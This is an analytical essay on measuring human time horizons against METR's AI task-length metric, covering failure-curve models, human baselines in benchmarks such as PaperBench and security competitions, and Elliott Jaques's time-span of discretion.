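Errors in task length affect the estimated growth rate of AI horizons less than they affect any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed variation in human times, repeated this 10,000 times, and found little effect on the date at which the trend reaches one-month tasks. The trend was also largely the same when they used only the fastest or only the slowest human time for each task. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors of a factor of two or three barely change the slope.

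### Which way the errors move the human and AI figures

The errors don't all push in the same direction, and some affect AI systems more than people.

| Source of error | Task lengths | Human horizon | AI horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping failed attempts | Too short, most of all where few people finish | Too low | Too low |
| Estimates for the longest tasks | Probably too long on average | Probably little changed, since 1.5 hours is far below these tasks | Too high for the strongest systems |
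| Random error in lengths | Too long or too short | Probably little changed at 50%, too low at 80% | Too high at 50% for the strongest systems, too low at 80% |
| Geometric mean instead of ordinary average | About a fifth shorter | About a fifth lower | About a fifth lower |

The human entries in the second and third rows are inferences, because METR ran its noise corrections only on AI systems. An hour and a half is well inside the range where those corrections made little difference to AI horizons.

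Dropping failures is a bigger problem for the human figure than for the AI figures, because the same human attempts determine both the success rate and the task length. When a slow person runs out of time, the task's recorded length gets shorter and the human success rate on it falls, but an AI system's success rate doesn't change. Some tasks on the human curve therefore look short and hard partly because the slower people who tried them ran out of time.

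The size of the gap between people and the best AI systems is therefore also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is eight times the human figure of 1.5 hours. If the AI figure is really 7 hours 38 minutes, the SIMEX estimate, and the human figure is 2.6 hours, as in the version of the worked example where everyone stops early, the ratio is about three. This calculation is rough, since lengthening the timed tasks would also raise the AI figure, but it shows that errors in task length could account for more than half of the apparent gap.

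## How does human success fall as tasks get longer?

Human success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time when a task was an hour and a half long and more than 20% of the time when it was 12 hours long, or eight times as long. The success rates of most AI systems fall faster. One explanation is that people recover better from their mistakes. The human data fit that explanation, but they also fit several others.

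### Three curves for failure

Researchers have fitted three curves to METR's results, all common in survival analysis, which describes how a risk changes over time. Here task length takes the place of time, so a person succeeds at a two-hour task by getting through two hours' worth of work without a failure that ends the attempt. The curves differ in how the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, changes as the work goes on.

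With a constant hazard, every minute of work carries the same risk. This suits a person whose task is a long chain of steps, each of which must go right, and who is as likely to slip in the eighth hour as in the first. The chance of success is

2^(−t/h)

where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Someone who completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Doubling the task length always squares the chance of success.

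The Weibull curve adds a number, k, that lets the risk change:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it would for a person who tires or whose early mistakes pile up. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it would for a person who may get stuck at the start but seldom fails once they understand the task.

METR fits the log-logistic curve, which is its usual formula in another form:

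1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The hazard rate falls throughout if the slope β is 1 or less, and rises at first and then falls if β is above 1. Educational testing has long used the curve to model the chance that a student correctly answers a question of a given difficulty, so the curve doesn't have to describe a process that unfolds step by step.

### People do better than a constant hazard predicts

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's AI results. He argued that it fits them roughly as well as METR's curve and needs only one number per system instead of two. He tested this informally by drawing constant-hazard curves over METR's charts for six agents. Some fitted better and others worse, and he called for a proper statistical comparison.

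He also noticed that human success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours, he calculated that people should succeed 25% of the time at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours. On METR's graph, they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours.

The last two predictions are wrong because Ord halved the success rate at each doubling of task length, although his own rule of thumb in the same paper is to square it. With a constant hazard, the success rate would be 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. The correction makes his point much stronger, since people did more than 50 times better than predicted at 12 hours, rather than about three times better as his figures imply.

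The 12-hour point is the weakest part of this evidence. Baseliners' pay stopped at eight hours, so METR is unlikely to have estimated a 12-hour task length by timing people, and the success rate on the graph may come more from the fitted curve than from counted successes. The conclusion doesn't depend on that point, because at 6 hours METR's fitted curve gives a human success rate of about 32%, five times the constant-hazard prediction.

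METR counted the results on the shortest tasks directly, so they provide a separate check. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, a person would fail a 30-second task about 0.4% of the time, or less than one expected failure in 249 attempts. People failed 13 of the 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, which take 30 seconds or less. METR's own staff made those attempts, so the results for short and long tasks come from different people. Even so, people do worse than a constant hazard predicts on very short tasks and better on long ones.

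### The Weibull fits

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate for AI agents as well, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The month before, Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with Weibull curves and found k below 1, meaning a declining hazard rate, for every AI system. Ord was persuaded because the difference from 1 was statistically significant in every case. He did not rely on the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter nearly always fits better.

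Hamilton's estimate for people was lower still, at about 0.37. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that he found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems. Ord says the AI values cluster around 0.6 and changed little as systems improved. Newer systems had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower at every length, though it changed with length in about the same way.

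Setting k to 0.37 matches the human success rate at 12 hours. Twelve hours is 8 times the 1.5-hour horizon, so the curve gives a success rate of 2^(−8^0.37), or about 22%. On this curve, a person's risk of failure per minute is about 5% one minute into the task, 0.3% at an hour and a half, and less than 0.1% at 12 hours. If the risk were constant, the same horizon would imply about 0.8% per minute throughout.

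An AI system with the same 1.5-hour horizon would succeed at only 9% of 12-hour tasks if its k were 0.6, and at 1% if its k were 0.9. It would do better than people on 15-minute tasks, though, succeeding 79% to 87% of the time compared with their 70%. Two solvers with the same 50% horizon can therefore have quite different success rates on much shorter or longer tasks.

Estimates of k for single systems are rough. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long while its 80% horizon was only average, the pattern a low k produces. But Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other AI systems. Ord could not explain this and suggested that the data for any one system may be too noisy.

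Human success may fall more slowly with task length than the measured curve shows, because dropping failed attempts shortens the recorded lengths of long tasks most. In the earlier worked example, this made human success appear to fall from 50% to 16% within one hour of recorded length. METR's measured human curve is much less steep than that, but the same effect probably steepens it somewhat.

### What the curves predict for a month of work

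The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost the same over the range where people have been timed. In the table, all three curves have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. A slope of 0.535 makes the log-logistic curve also match the 22% success rate at 16 hours that *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes from METR's fitted curve.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Log-logistic, β = 0.535 |
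|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 70% | 72% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 31% | 32% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 22% | 25% |
| 167 hours | about 0% | 2% | 7% |

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. At that length the log-logistic prediction is almost four times the Weibull one, and no human data exist to show which is more accurate.

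Collecting the data would take a lot of labor. The two curves predict about 2 and 7 successes per 100 attempts, and 100 people working a full month each would put in 16,700 hours, more than six times the human work behind METR's original study. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives a human success rate of about 3% at one month. The log-logistic curve predicts roughly that rate at 720 hours, so the post probably counted every hour in a calendar month instead of only working hours.

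A month-long task would also differ in kind from the tasks the curve is based on. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work involves collaboration. Extending the curve to 167 hours therefore means assuming that people fail at long collaborative projects in the same way as at short solo tasks.

The curves also differ for short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon of AI systems, the task length at which they succeed 99% of the time, at about a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. For people, the 99% horizon would be about one second on the log-logistic curve and 0.06 seconds on the Weibull curve, and no one can read a question in 0.06 seconds. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

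Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he considers the choice open. The choice hardly affects estimates of a human 50% horizon, but it greatly affects any claim about how people would do on tasks that last weeks.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

A longer task is more likely to contain a step that is too hard for the person attempting it. The analysis so far leaves this out, because it treats a long task as a longer run of the same kind of work. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models success as decided by the hardest step, so task length acts as a rating of difficulty, much like a chess player's rating, rather than a count of steps.

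In Hilton's model, the task and the solver each get a set of random numbers drawn from the same distribution, and the solver succeeds if its highest number is greater than the task's highest. A solver with m numbers succeeds on a task with n numbers with probability m/(m + n), because the highest number overall is equally likely to be any one of them. If a task's count of numbers is proportional to its length, the success rate falls with task length along a log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. The solver then succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon, a third of the time on tasks twice as long, and a ninth on tasks eight times as long.

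The name refers to the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each side has a strength and a side's odds of winning are its strength divided by its opponent's. Doubling a task's length doubles its strength, which adds about 120 points to its rating on the chess Elo scale.

Hilton tested the prediction with METR's code. Slopes for 14 AI systems ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1, as he would expect if errors in the task lengths flattened the curves. The human slope was 0.56, lower than any AI system's. A slope of 1 predicts that people succeed on 11% of 12-hour tasks. That is about half the observed rate, but much closer to it than the 0.4% that a constant hazard predicts.

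If people fail long tasks because one step is beyond them, as the hardest-step account holds, checking their work or taking another day won't help. Careful checking would let them complete more long tasks if they were failing through small slips. Both kinds of failure happen, and Hilton grants that his model leaves out failures on easier steps, just as the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors.

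Ord replied by suggesting a model that combines the two approaches. The solver faces a series of challenges, each with its own chance of success, and must pass them all. The hazard is constant in the special case where every challenge is equally hard, and another special case is close to Hilton's model. Hilton agreed that in the ideal model longer tasks would have both more steps and harder steps, but expected the data to be too noisy to fit such a model in the near future.

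*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that task length combines how repetitive a task is with how hard it is, and that the intuition that people can work reliably for weeks applies mainly to repetitive work. Entering invoices for a month involves no step harder than those in the first day, but a month spent trying to prove a theorem may depend on one idea that never comes. Human success at 167 hours could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on which kind of task a test contains.

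### Do people recover better from mistakes?

Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better than AI agents at correcting subtasks that have gone wrong. This would explain the flatter human curve, because people could recover from mistakes that would make an agent fail the task.

If better recovery made curves flatter, AI systems that recover better should have flatter curves. METR's reading of failed runs allows a rough check. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and they report that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes. Yet the slope hardly changed, since Hilton's figure was 0.78 for that version of GPT-4 and 0.74 for o1. The samples are small, and repeating a failed action is only one way of failing to recover.

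More recent systems have flatter curves. Zhao's estimates imply slopes of about 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's newer suite, not far above the human slope of 0.56. Better recovery from mistakes could be one reason, but errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks also flatten the curves of the strongest systems.

A more serious problem is that pooled data can show a falling hazard even when no individual's hazard falls. Suppose every attempt has a constant hazard, but half of the attempts have a half-life of 30 minutes, because the task is hard or the person lacks the background, and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The pooled success rates are 51% at 1.5 hours, 41% at 3 hours, 33% at 6 hours and 22% at 12 hours, which almost exactly match the human figures. The pooled hazard falls without anyone recovering from mistakes. Nearly all the attempts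 with the short half-life have failed by 3 hours, so almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the other half.

With only two groups, the example gives 84% success on 15-minute tasks, well above the fitted curves, which give about 70%. A wider range of half-lives would lower the 84%. Ord raised the same possibility in 2025, both for the mixture of people behind the human curve and for the mixture of tasks behind every curve.

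The tasks do vary widely. Moss found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a sizable share of them were as hard for AI systems as typical tasks 22 times as long. Each AI curve combines one system's results across these tasks. The human curve also combines results from 140 people, some of whom were working outside their field. This extra variation would make the human curve flatter than the AI curves even if each person failed in the same way as an AI agent. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people recover better.

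Zhao has proved that the problem is general. The proof, which rests on established results about mixed populations, assumes that every task's hazard changes with length in the same way, multiplied by a number for that task's difficulty, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then come from tasks whose own Weibull shape k is any value of β or more. The human slope is about 0.535, so the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls during a task (k between 0.535 and 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). More attempts at new tasks could not show which of these is true.

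Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. In this model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), more than twice if it falls during the task (k < 1), and less than twice if it rises (k > 1). On the human curve at 1.5 hours, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 33% of the time if k were 0.535, 41% if k were 1, and 45% if k were 2.

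In METR's repeated runs of AI systems, Zhao found no clear evidence that any system's hazard falls during a task. The results pointed to a rising hazard for five leading systems in the original suite. In the newer suite, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading systems when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

These findings depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a shorter task behaves like the beginning of a longer one. A rising hazard could mean that an agent's errors compound, or only that tasks get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. Likewise, the k below 1 that Hamilton found for every AI system does not show that any system becomes less likely to fail as it works.

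The same test is hard to run on people because they remember the task. Someone who solved a debugging problem on Monday will solve it in a few minutes on Tuesday, and someone who failed may have worked out the answer overnight. Even if people forgot the task, the test would need many attempts. About 600 pairs at 1.5 hours would reduce the standard error to two percentage points, half the gap between a constant hazard and a k of 2.

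Using different people for the two attempts avoids the memory problem, and METR already has about four attempts at a typical task. Comparing different people's results on the same task could show how much tasks vary in difficulty, but differences in skill between people would still affect the curve. To learn whether people recover from mistakes, researchers would have to observe them making mistakes, as studies of error rates in office work do.

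## What happened when people attempted long tasks in other AI benchmarks?

Researchers have rarely asked people to attempt tasks that take a working day or more in other AI benchmarks, and few people have finished one. In the longest study, machine-learning researchers spent up to 48 hours each trying to replicate published papers, and none replicated a whole paper. In another, 157 people, from novices to those with some security background, attempted simulated cyberattacks, and nearly all failed the harder ones. Neither result gives a human time horizon, because what failure shows depends on how a study scores people.

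| How people are scored | What the results can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A graded score after a fixed time | How scores rise with hours worked | A failure rate, until someone sets a pass mark |
| Pass or fail, with a right to quit | How often people succeed and how often they give up | How long the quitters would have needed |
| A competition | How fast the successful teams were | How many teams tried a challenge and failed |

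### Replicating research papers

In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent or a person tries to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper without using the original code. The benchmark divides each replication into many small requirements, such as implementing a method or matching a particular result. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the replication meets.

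PaperBench recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one, and collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers. People worked on the papers they felt most confident about, so they were probably better matched to their tasks than METR's participants were. They worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their results don't measure unaided human performance.

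After the first week, the researchers graded all 12 attempts and extended only the best one for each paper. This ended the other eight attempts, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people would have given up. One of the four extended attempts ended at 24 hours, and the other three had an average score of 41.4% after 48 hours.

On average, these three attempts met 72.4% of the requirements for writing code, but only 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results. None can have been a full replication, because even one would have raised the average for matching results to at least 33%.

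The human success rate therefore depends on the pass mark. If a pass requires replicating the whole paper, nobody passed, even in the best of three attempts and with more than a working week. If the pass mark is the 26.6% that OpenAI's o1 scored on the same papers, the average human score is well above it.

The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, so people worked for less than that. Starace and colleagues estimate that each replication takes an expert at least several days. All the attempts were too short to show how much longer than 48 hours a full replication would take.

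### Eight hours and a score

RE-Bench, the 2024 benchmark that supplied seven eight-hour tasks to METR's first suite, sets no finishing point for its tasks. According to Starace and colleagues, most of the tasks have a function that scores the current solution.

This design works well for comparing progress over time. Starace and colleagues found that an AI agent was ahead of people in the early hours and behind them later, and they report that RE-Bench had shown the same pattern. But the design gives no failure rate, because everyone gets a score.

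When scores are converted to pass or fail, the failure rate depends largely on the pass mark. METR's mark is an average human score. If the scores are spread evenly around the average, half of the people pass. If one person does far better than the rest, fewer pass. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 average 0.8, so only one person in four passes.

Judging by METR's counts, apparently none of the human RE-Bench attempts was scored as a success. If METR's human curve includes those attempts as failures, they lower it at eight hours. Under the pass mark that METR applies to AI agents, perhaps half of them would be successes, and the curve would be higher.

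### Pass or fail, with a right to quit

BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, let people give up on a question after two hours. Attempts that ended in quitting are censored because they might have succeeded with more time, so the quitting rate is not the share of people who could never have answered. Solve times over two hours come only from people who chose to continue, who were probably the ones making progress.

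*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the horizons of AI systems that answer without written reasoning, also collected 733 human attempts at problems from 12 families of benchmarks. The participants were recruited through the researchers' professional networks, and 495 of their attempts (67.5%) were correct. Like METR, the paper bases its human times on only the correct attempts. The success rate is an average over problems of different lengths. Splitting the attempts by length would give a second human success curve to compare with METR's, though probably only for short tasks.

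The largest recent study of people on hard pass-or-fail tasks is a randomised trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted three simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without the tools.

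In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), participants had eight hours to work on the attacks. So few people finished the harder ones that researchers using METR's method would have had few or no completion times to average, and would have had to estimate the lengths of those tasks.

These failures probably came more from missing knowledge than from the length of the work. When Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each one in under an hour. An hour of the agent's work could take an expert several hours, but a security specialist might still have finished within the eight hours.

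The trial's results also hint at where people got stuck. AI tools helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the tools gave them basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If so, many novices without AI probably stalled near the start, which is the pattern a falling hazard rate describes. But the evidence is weak because most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

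### Security competitions

In capture-the-flag competitions, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. These competitions attract far more people than any benchmark's developers could pay to take part. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, entered AI agents in two of them and also published the human teams' results.

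The smaller competition had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours, and 158 of its 403 registered teams solved at least one challenge. The larger one, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and ran from 21 to 26 March 2025, and 3,994 of its 8,129 registered teams solved at least one. About 61% of teams in the smaller competition and 51% in the larger one therefore solved nothing, but these are not failure rates, since some teams may never have opened a challenge.

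In Cyber Apocalypse, an AI agent that solved 20 of the 62 challenges came 859th, so nearly four in five of the teams that solved anything solved less than a third of the challenges. In the smaller competition, an AI agent that solved 14 of the 20 challenges came 66th. The 59 human teams that ranked above it each solved at least 70% of the challenges, and they made up 39% of the 152 human teams that solved anything.

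The smaller competition was much easier because Petrov and Volkov had set its difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges. Success rates in competitions thus depend heavily on which challenges the organisers choose, and also on which ones teams attempt. Teams in Cyber Apocalypse averaged just over two players and had 62 challenges to choose from, so they had good reason to skip the ones that looked slow.

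Hack The Box, the company that ran both events, also reports the median time from when a participant first opens a challenge to when they submit the flag. This leaves out everyone who failed to solve the challenge, which makes challenges look shorter than they are, as in METR's method. But the clock presumably also runs while people sleep, eat or work on other challenges, which makes challenges look longer.

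Solution times also depend on skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that beginners took an average of 3.0 hours to solve one challenge, while intermediate players took 1.7 hours. On the slowest of several challenges, players took 7.7 hours on average with a standard deviation of 9.1 hours, so a few people must have taken far longer than the rest.

Some studies record only the best teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares AI agents with the top ten human teams. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark built from past competition challenges, records the fastest team's time for each task. For challenges from Hack The Box, it counts only the eight teams that solved everything.

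The fastest team can finish in much less time than a typical team. If solve times vary as much as in the earlier worked example, the fastest of 100 teams would typically need about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of eight a little over a third.

This helps to explain why two 2025 studies that applied METR's method to security tasks found such different horizons for AI systems. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used Cybench's fastest times, which range from 2 minutes to 25 hours, and found that the best systems had a horizon of 6 minutes. Petrov and Volkov used the times from Cyber Apocalypse and found a horizon of about an hour. Using median times instead of fastest ones could raise Peters's estimate to something like half an hour. Peters agreed with a reader that relying on fastest times could be a significant reason for his low figures.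 The tasks and the AI agents also differed, so the choice of human times is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Competitions reward speed, because ties are broken by who was faster. METR's speed bonus has a similar effect. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR describes its pay scheme as pushing task times towards a lower bound on human time.

### Measured and estimated times

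Most recent benchmarks that give human times for long tasks rely at least partly on estimates. The best check on such estimates outside METR's suite comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work. For 96 of its tasks, experts who had not written or reviewed them did the work from scratch. The estimated time was 1.70 hours and the actual time was 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. The paper reports 33% because it compares the actual time for these 96 tasks with the estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.

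An average error of 24% is small compared with the other problems in measuring human horizons, but it comes from tasks of an hour or two. METR's estimates for single tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Nobody has done a similar check on a large set of tasks that take days.

Other benchmarks get their human task times in different ways. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday computer work, asked two annotators to estimate a range, such as 2 to 5 hours, for each of its 108 tasks. It combined the midpoints into a single time for each task, with a maximum of 6 hours. GDPval, a 2025 set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, uses times reported by the people who wrote the tasks, with corrections from reviewers. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times from how well AI models perform. It estimates that most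 medal-level results in machine-learning competitions would take a person between 4 and 64 hours. These predictions can't show what people are able to do, because they don't use any person's attempt at those tasks.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks in its main security suite, and that the other task lengths are estimates. The longest task is 12 hours, and only six are eight hours or more. AISI has only a few human times for those six.

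AISI also tests AI systems on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for it, while AISI has elsewhere estimated 20 hours. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the average error in *APEX-Agents*. The best AI run in the AISI paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equates to about 6 of the 14 hours, so the last ten steps would take an expert longer than the first 22.

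### Why there are so few long human attempts

Very few studies from 2026 had people work on a single task for more than a working day. RAND's participants had eight hours, and the experts in *APEX-Agents* needed less than an hour and a half on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that do long tasks, argues that more benchmarks need to report human times for measurements like METR's to apply to more than a few benchmarks.

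Cost is one reason some benchmarks of long tasks lack human baselines. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests how well AI agents turn web research into documents, has no controlled human baseline. The paper estimates from document edit logs that a task takes about 3 hours, so paying one person $15 an hour to do all 110 tasks would cost $4,950. At METR's base pay of $50 to $100 an hour, it would cost $16,500 to $33,000. If each task took 40 hours and three people attempted each one, the cost at METR's rates would be between $660,000 and $1.3 million.

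Studies that do hire professionals often hire only a few. In a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ten security experts took part in testing that covered 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The experts would have had to attempt about 29 tasks each for every task to get one human attempt.

### Where success drops below half

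People in these studies failed more often than not when they lacked the background for a task or had too little time. The clearest example of missing background is RAND's study, where most participants failed the harder attacks within eight hours and an AI agent later needed less than one hour. PaperBench's participants knew the field and had chosen papers that suited them, but 48 hours was too little time to replicate a whole paper. People with several months might have succeeded, so this result sets no upper limit on the human horizon.

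Well-matched people had more encouraging results on shorter tasks. The experts who repeated the 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents* had not seen them before, but their job included checking that the tasks were feasible. They found problems in about a tenth of them, all minor, which suggests that they completed most of the tasks. The average task took them 1.37 hours, close to the length at which METR's baseliners failed half the time. The comparison is loose because the tasks were professional office work rather than software engineering, and the researchers did not set out to measure a failure rate. But it supports the view that the hour-and-a-half figure is partly a result of how METR matched and paid its baseliners.

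For people who know their field, success on pass-or-fail tasks could therefore drop below half at any task length beyond about an hour and a half. AISI's few expert times for tasks of eight hours or more don't narrow this down, because they don't include the number of experts who failed.

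## How was human capacity for long work measured before AI benchmarks?

By the 1950s, Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and management theorist, was measuring people's work in units of time, and he later used the term "time horizon" for what a person can do. His horizons run from a day to decades, far longer than the hour and a half that METR's baseliners reached. But they measure how long an employer trusts someone with a task, not how often that person succeeds. Research on spreadsheet errors and software projects comes closer to measuring a success rate, although spreadsheet studies count mistakes and project records describe teams.

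### Time-span of discretion

Jaques's time-span of discretion is the length of the longest task that a role entrusts to someone before a superior can tell whether they used their judgement well. He developed the measure as a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British manufacturer with recurring disputes over pay, published it in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956) and revised it in *Time-Span Handbook* (1964). Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in a critical report also called *Measurement of Responsibility*, explain his reasoning. Every job has a prescribed part, where a manager can check the work against a rule, and a discretionary part, where the worker has to use judgement. Nobody can measure judgement directly, but managers leave workers alone for longer when they rely on their judgement, so Jaques measured how long the manager leaves the worker alone.

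An analyst finds the time-span by interviewing the manager of the person in the role. Each task the manager lists must have an objective, a start and a target date. "To sell our product" has no end, so it doesn't count, but training a set number of new operators in a year does. If the person has several tasks at once, the longest one sets the time-span.

In simpler jobs, where the manager hands out one task at a time, the analyst works out when the manager would notice slightly poor work. Jaques's *Equitable Payment* (1961) gives the example of a clerk who checks invoices. The manager can't say how many a day would be too few, so the analyst suggests numbers from one to a thousand until they arrive at a target of 30 to 35. In Laner and colleagues' calculation, a clerk who checks only 28 or 29 a day is 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks, and the manager may need another two weeks to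 be sure that something is wrong. The clerk's time-span is therefore four weeks.

At that pace an invoice takes about 15 minutes. METR would time the invoice, so the same job would be about 15 minutes long on its scale and four weeks long on Jaques's.

Jaques sorted roles into levels by time-span. *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work* (Jordan, Mills and colleagues, 1992) lists his seven levels, with time-spans of 3 months, 1 year, 2 years, 5 years, 10 years, 20 years and 50 years. Ivanov, a follower of Jaques, starts the lowest level at one day and adds an eighth that runs from 50 to 100 years. A 50-year task outlasts almost any career, so nobody could check the top levels by watching one person finish such a task.

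Jaques later applied the idea to people as well as roles. A person's time horizon was the longest stretch of work they could plan and carry through. *Elliot Jaques’ Concept of Time-Horizon* (2011), a blog post, quotes his phrase for it, "working outreach in time". He believed that it grew with age, and *Elliott Jaques*, a promotional page about his work, describes capability as maturing from infancy through old age. Assignments that lengthen over a career are weak evidence for this, because employers also give people longer tasks for length of service.

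### Independent tests

Laner and colleagues tried the method over 18 months in several industrial plants in the San Francisco Bay Area. They accepted it as a measurement because the analyst doesn't have to rate anyone and a month means the same to everybody. They estimated its precision at about ±20%, based on the rounding that Jaques recommended. Different observers could disagree by more than that, especially about jobs with one task at a time. The team knew of no analyst who would defend even his own results on those jobs with complete confidence.

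The main risk in measuring senior jobs was missing a task. Jaques describes a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all connected with planning and new equipment. The team found that running a plant, which takes up most of such a manager's time, involved no task longer than about a year and a half. Someone describing the role could easily forget the five-year project, which would make the measured time-span 70% too short.

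Jaques's original method protected against this by checking the manager's list against the worker's own account. To save time, his 1964 version relied on the manager alone. Laner and colleagues thought the original method more reliable but conceded that observing a full cycle of tasks in a vice-president's job could take five to seven years.

Much of the evidence that time-span measures responsibility came from pay. People whose jobs had similar time-spans named similar amounts as fair pay, even when the jobs had little else in common. But graphs from Jaques's collaborators showed the widest disagreement among wage earners, who probably also wanted their pay to reflect effort, qualifications and experience. Glacier's wage earners refused to let the method replace the existing system, even as a trial. *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, a profile in the magazine strategy+business, raises the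 broader suspicion that his theory merely justifies bureaucracy.

None of this evidence concerns whether people finish long tasks. Jaques counted the rise of time-spans with rank in the method's favour, but managers decide who gets the long tasks, and they would probably choose senior staff even if senior staff were no better at completing them.

Jordan and colleagues came closer to testing the claim about people. Two psychologists each interviewed the same 16 students and judged the highest level of work each student had done in any part of life, including sport and holiday jobs. They agreed on 13 of the 16. Only the lowest two levels were realistic for students, so by guessing they would have agreed on about eight, and on 13 or more about 1% of the time. In all three disagreements, one psychologist had heard about an earlier activity that the other had missed. Their agreement doesn't show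 that a student at the second level could complete a one-year task, because nobody set the students any tasks.

### Time-span and the 50% time horizon

Jaques's measure and METR's share a unit and almost nothing else.

| | Jaques's time-span | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A role, and in his later work a person | An AI system or a group of people |
| Evidence | A manager's account of the longest task in the role | Successes and failures on many tasks |
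| Effect of a failure | None | Lowers the horizon |
| Help from colleagues | Allowed, and normal in senior roles | Not part of the test |
| Changes of plan | Part of the job | Allowed, but the target stays fixed |
| Unit | Calendar time from assignment to target date | Working time of people who succeed |

Most importantly, Jaques used a task's target completion date and ignored the actual one, so a manager whose five-year expansion collapses has the same time-span as one whose expansion succeeds. A role's time-span therefore can't be converted into the task length at which people succeed 50% of the time, or at any other rate.

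Calendar time can also greatly overstate the work in a task. A manager who spends an hour a week on a five-year project has the same five-year time-span as someone who works on nothing else for those five years. The manager puts in 260 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, while the other person puts in about 10,000 hours.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Research on human error records the failures that Jaques's method leaves out. Spreadsheets suit this research because each cell is a small step that someone gets right or wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviewed 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Large-scale inspections of commercial code found a similar rate among programmers, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Novices typically make about twice as many errors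 as experienced people, but the rate hardly falls after about six months of experience.

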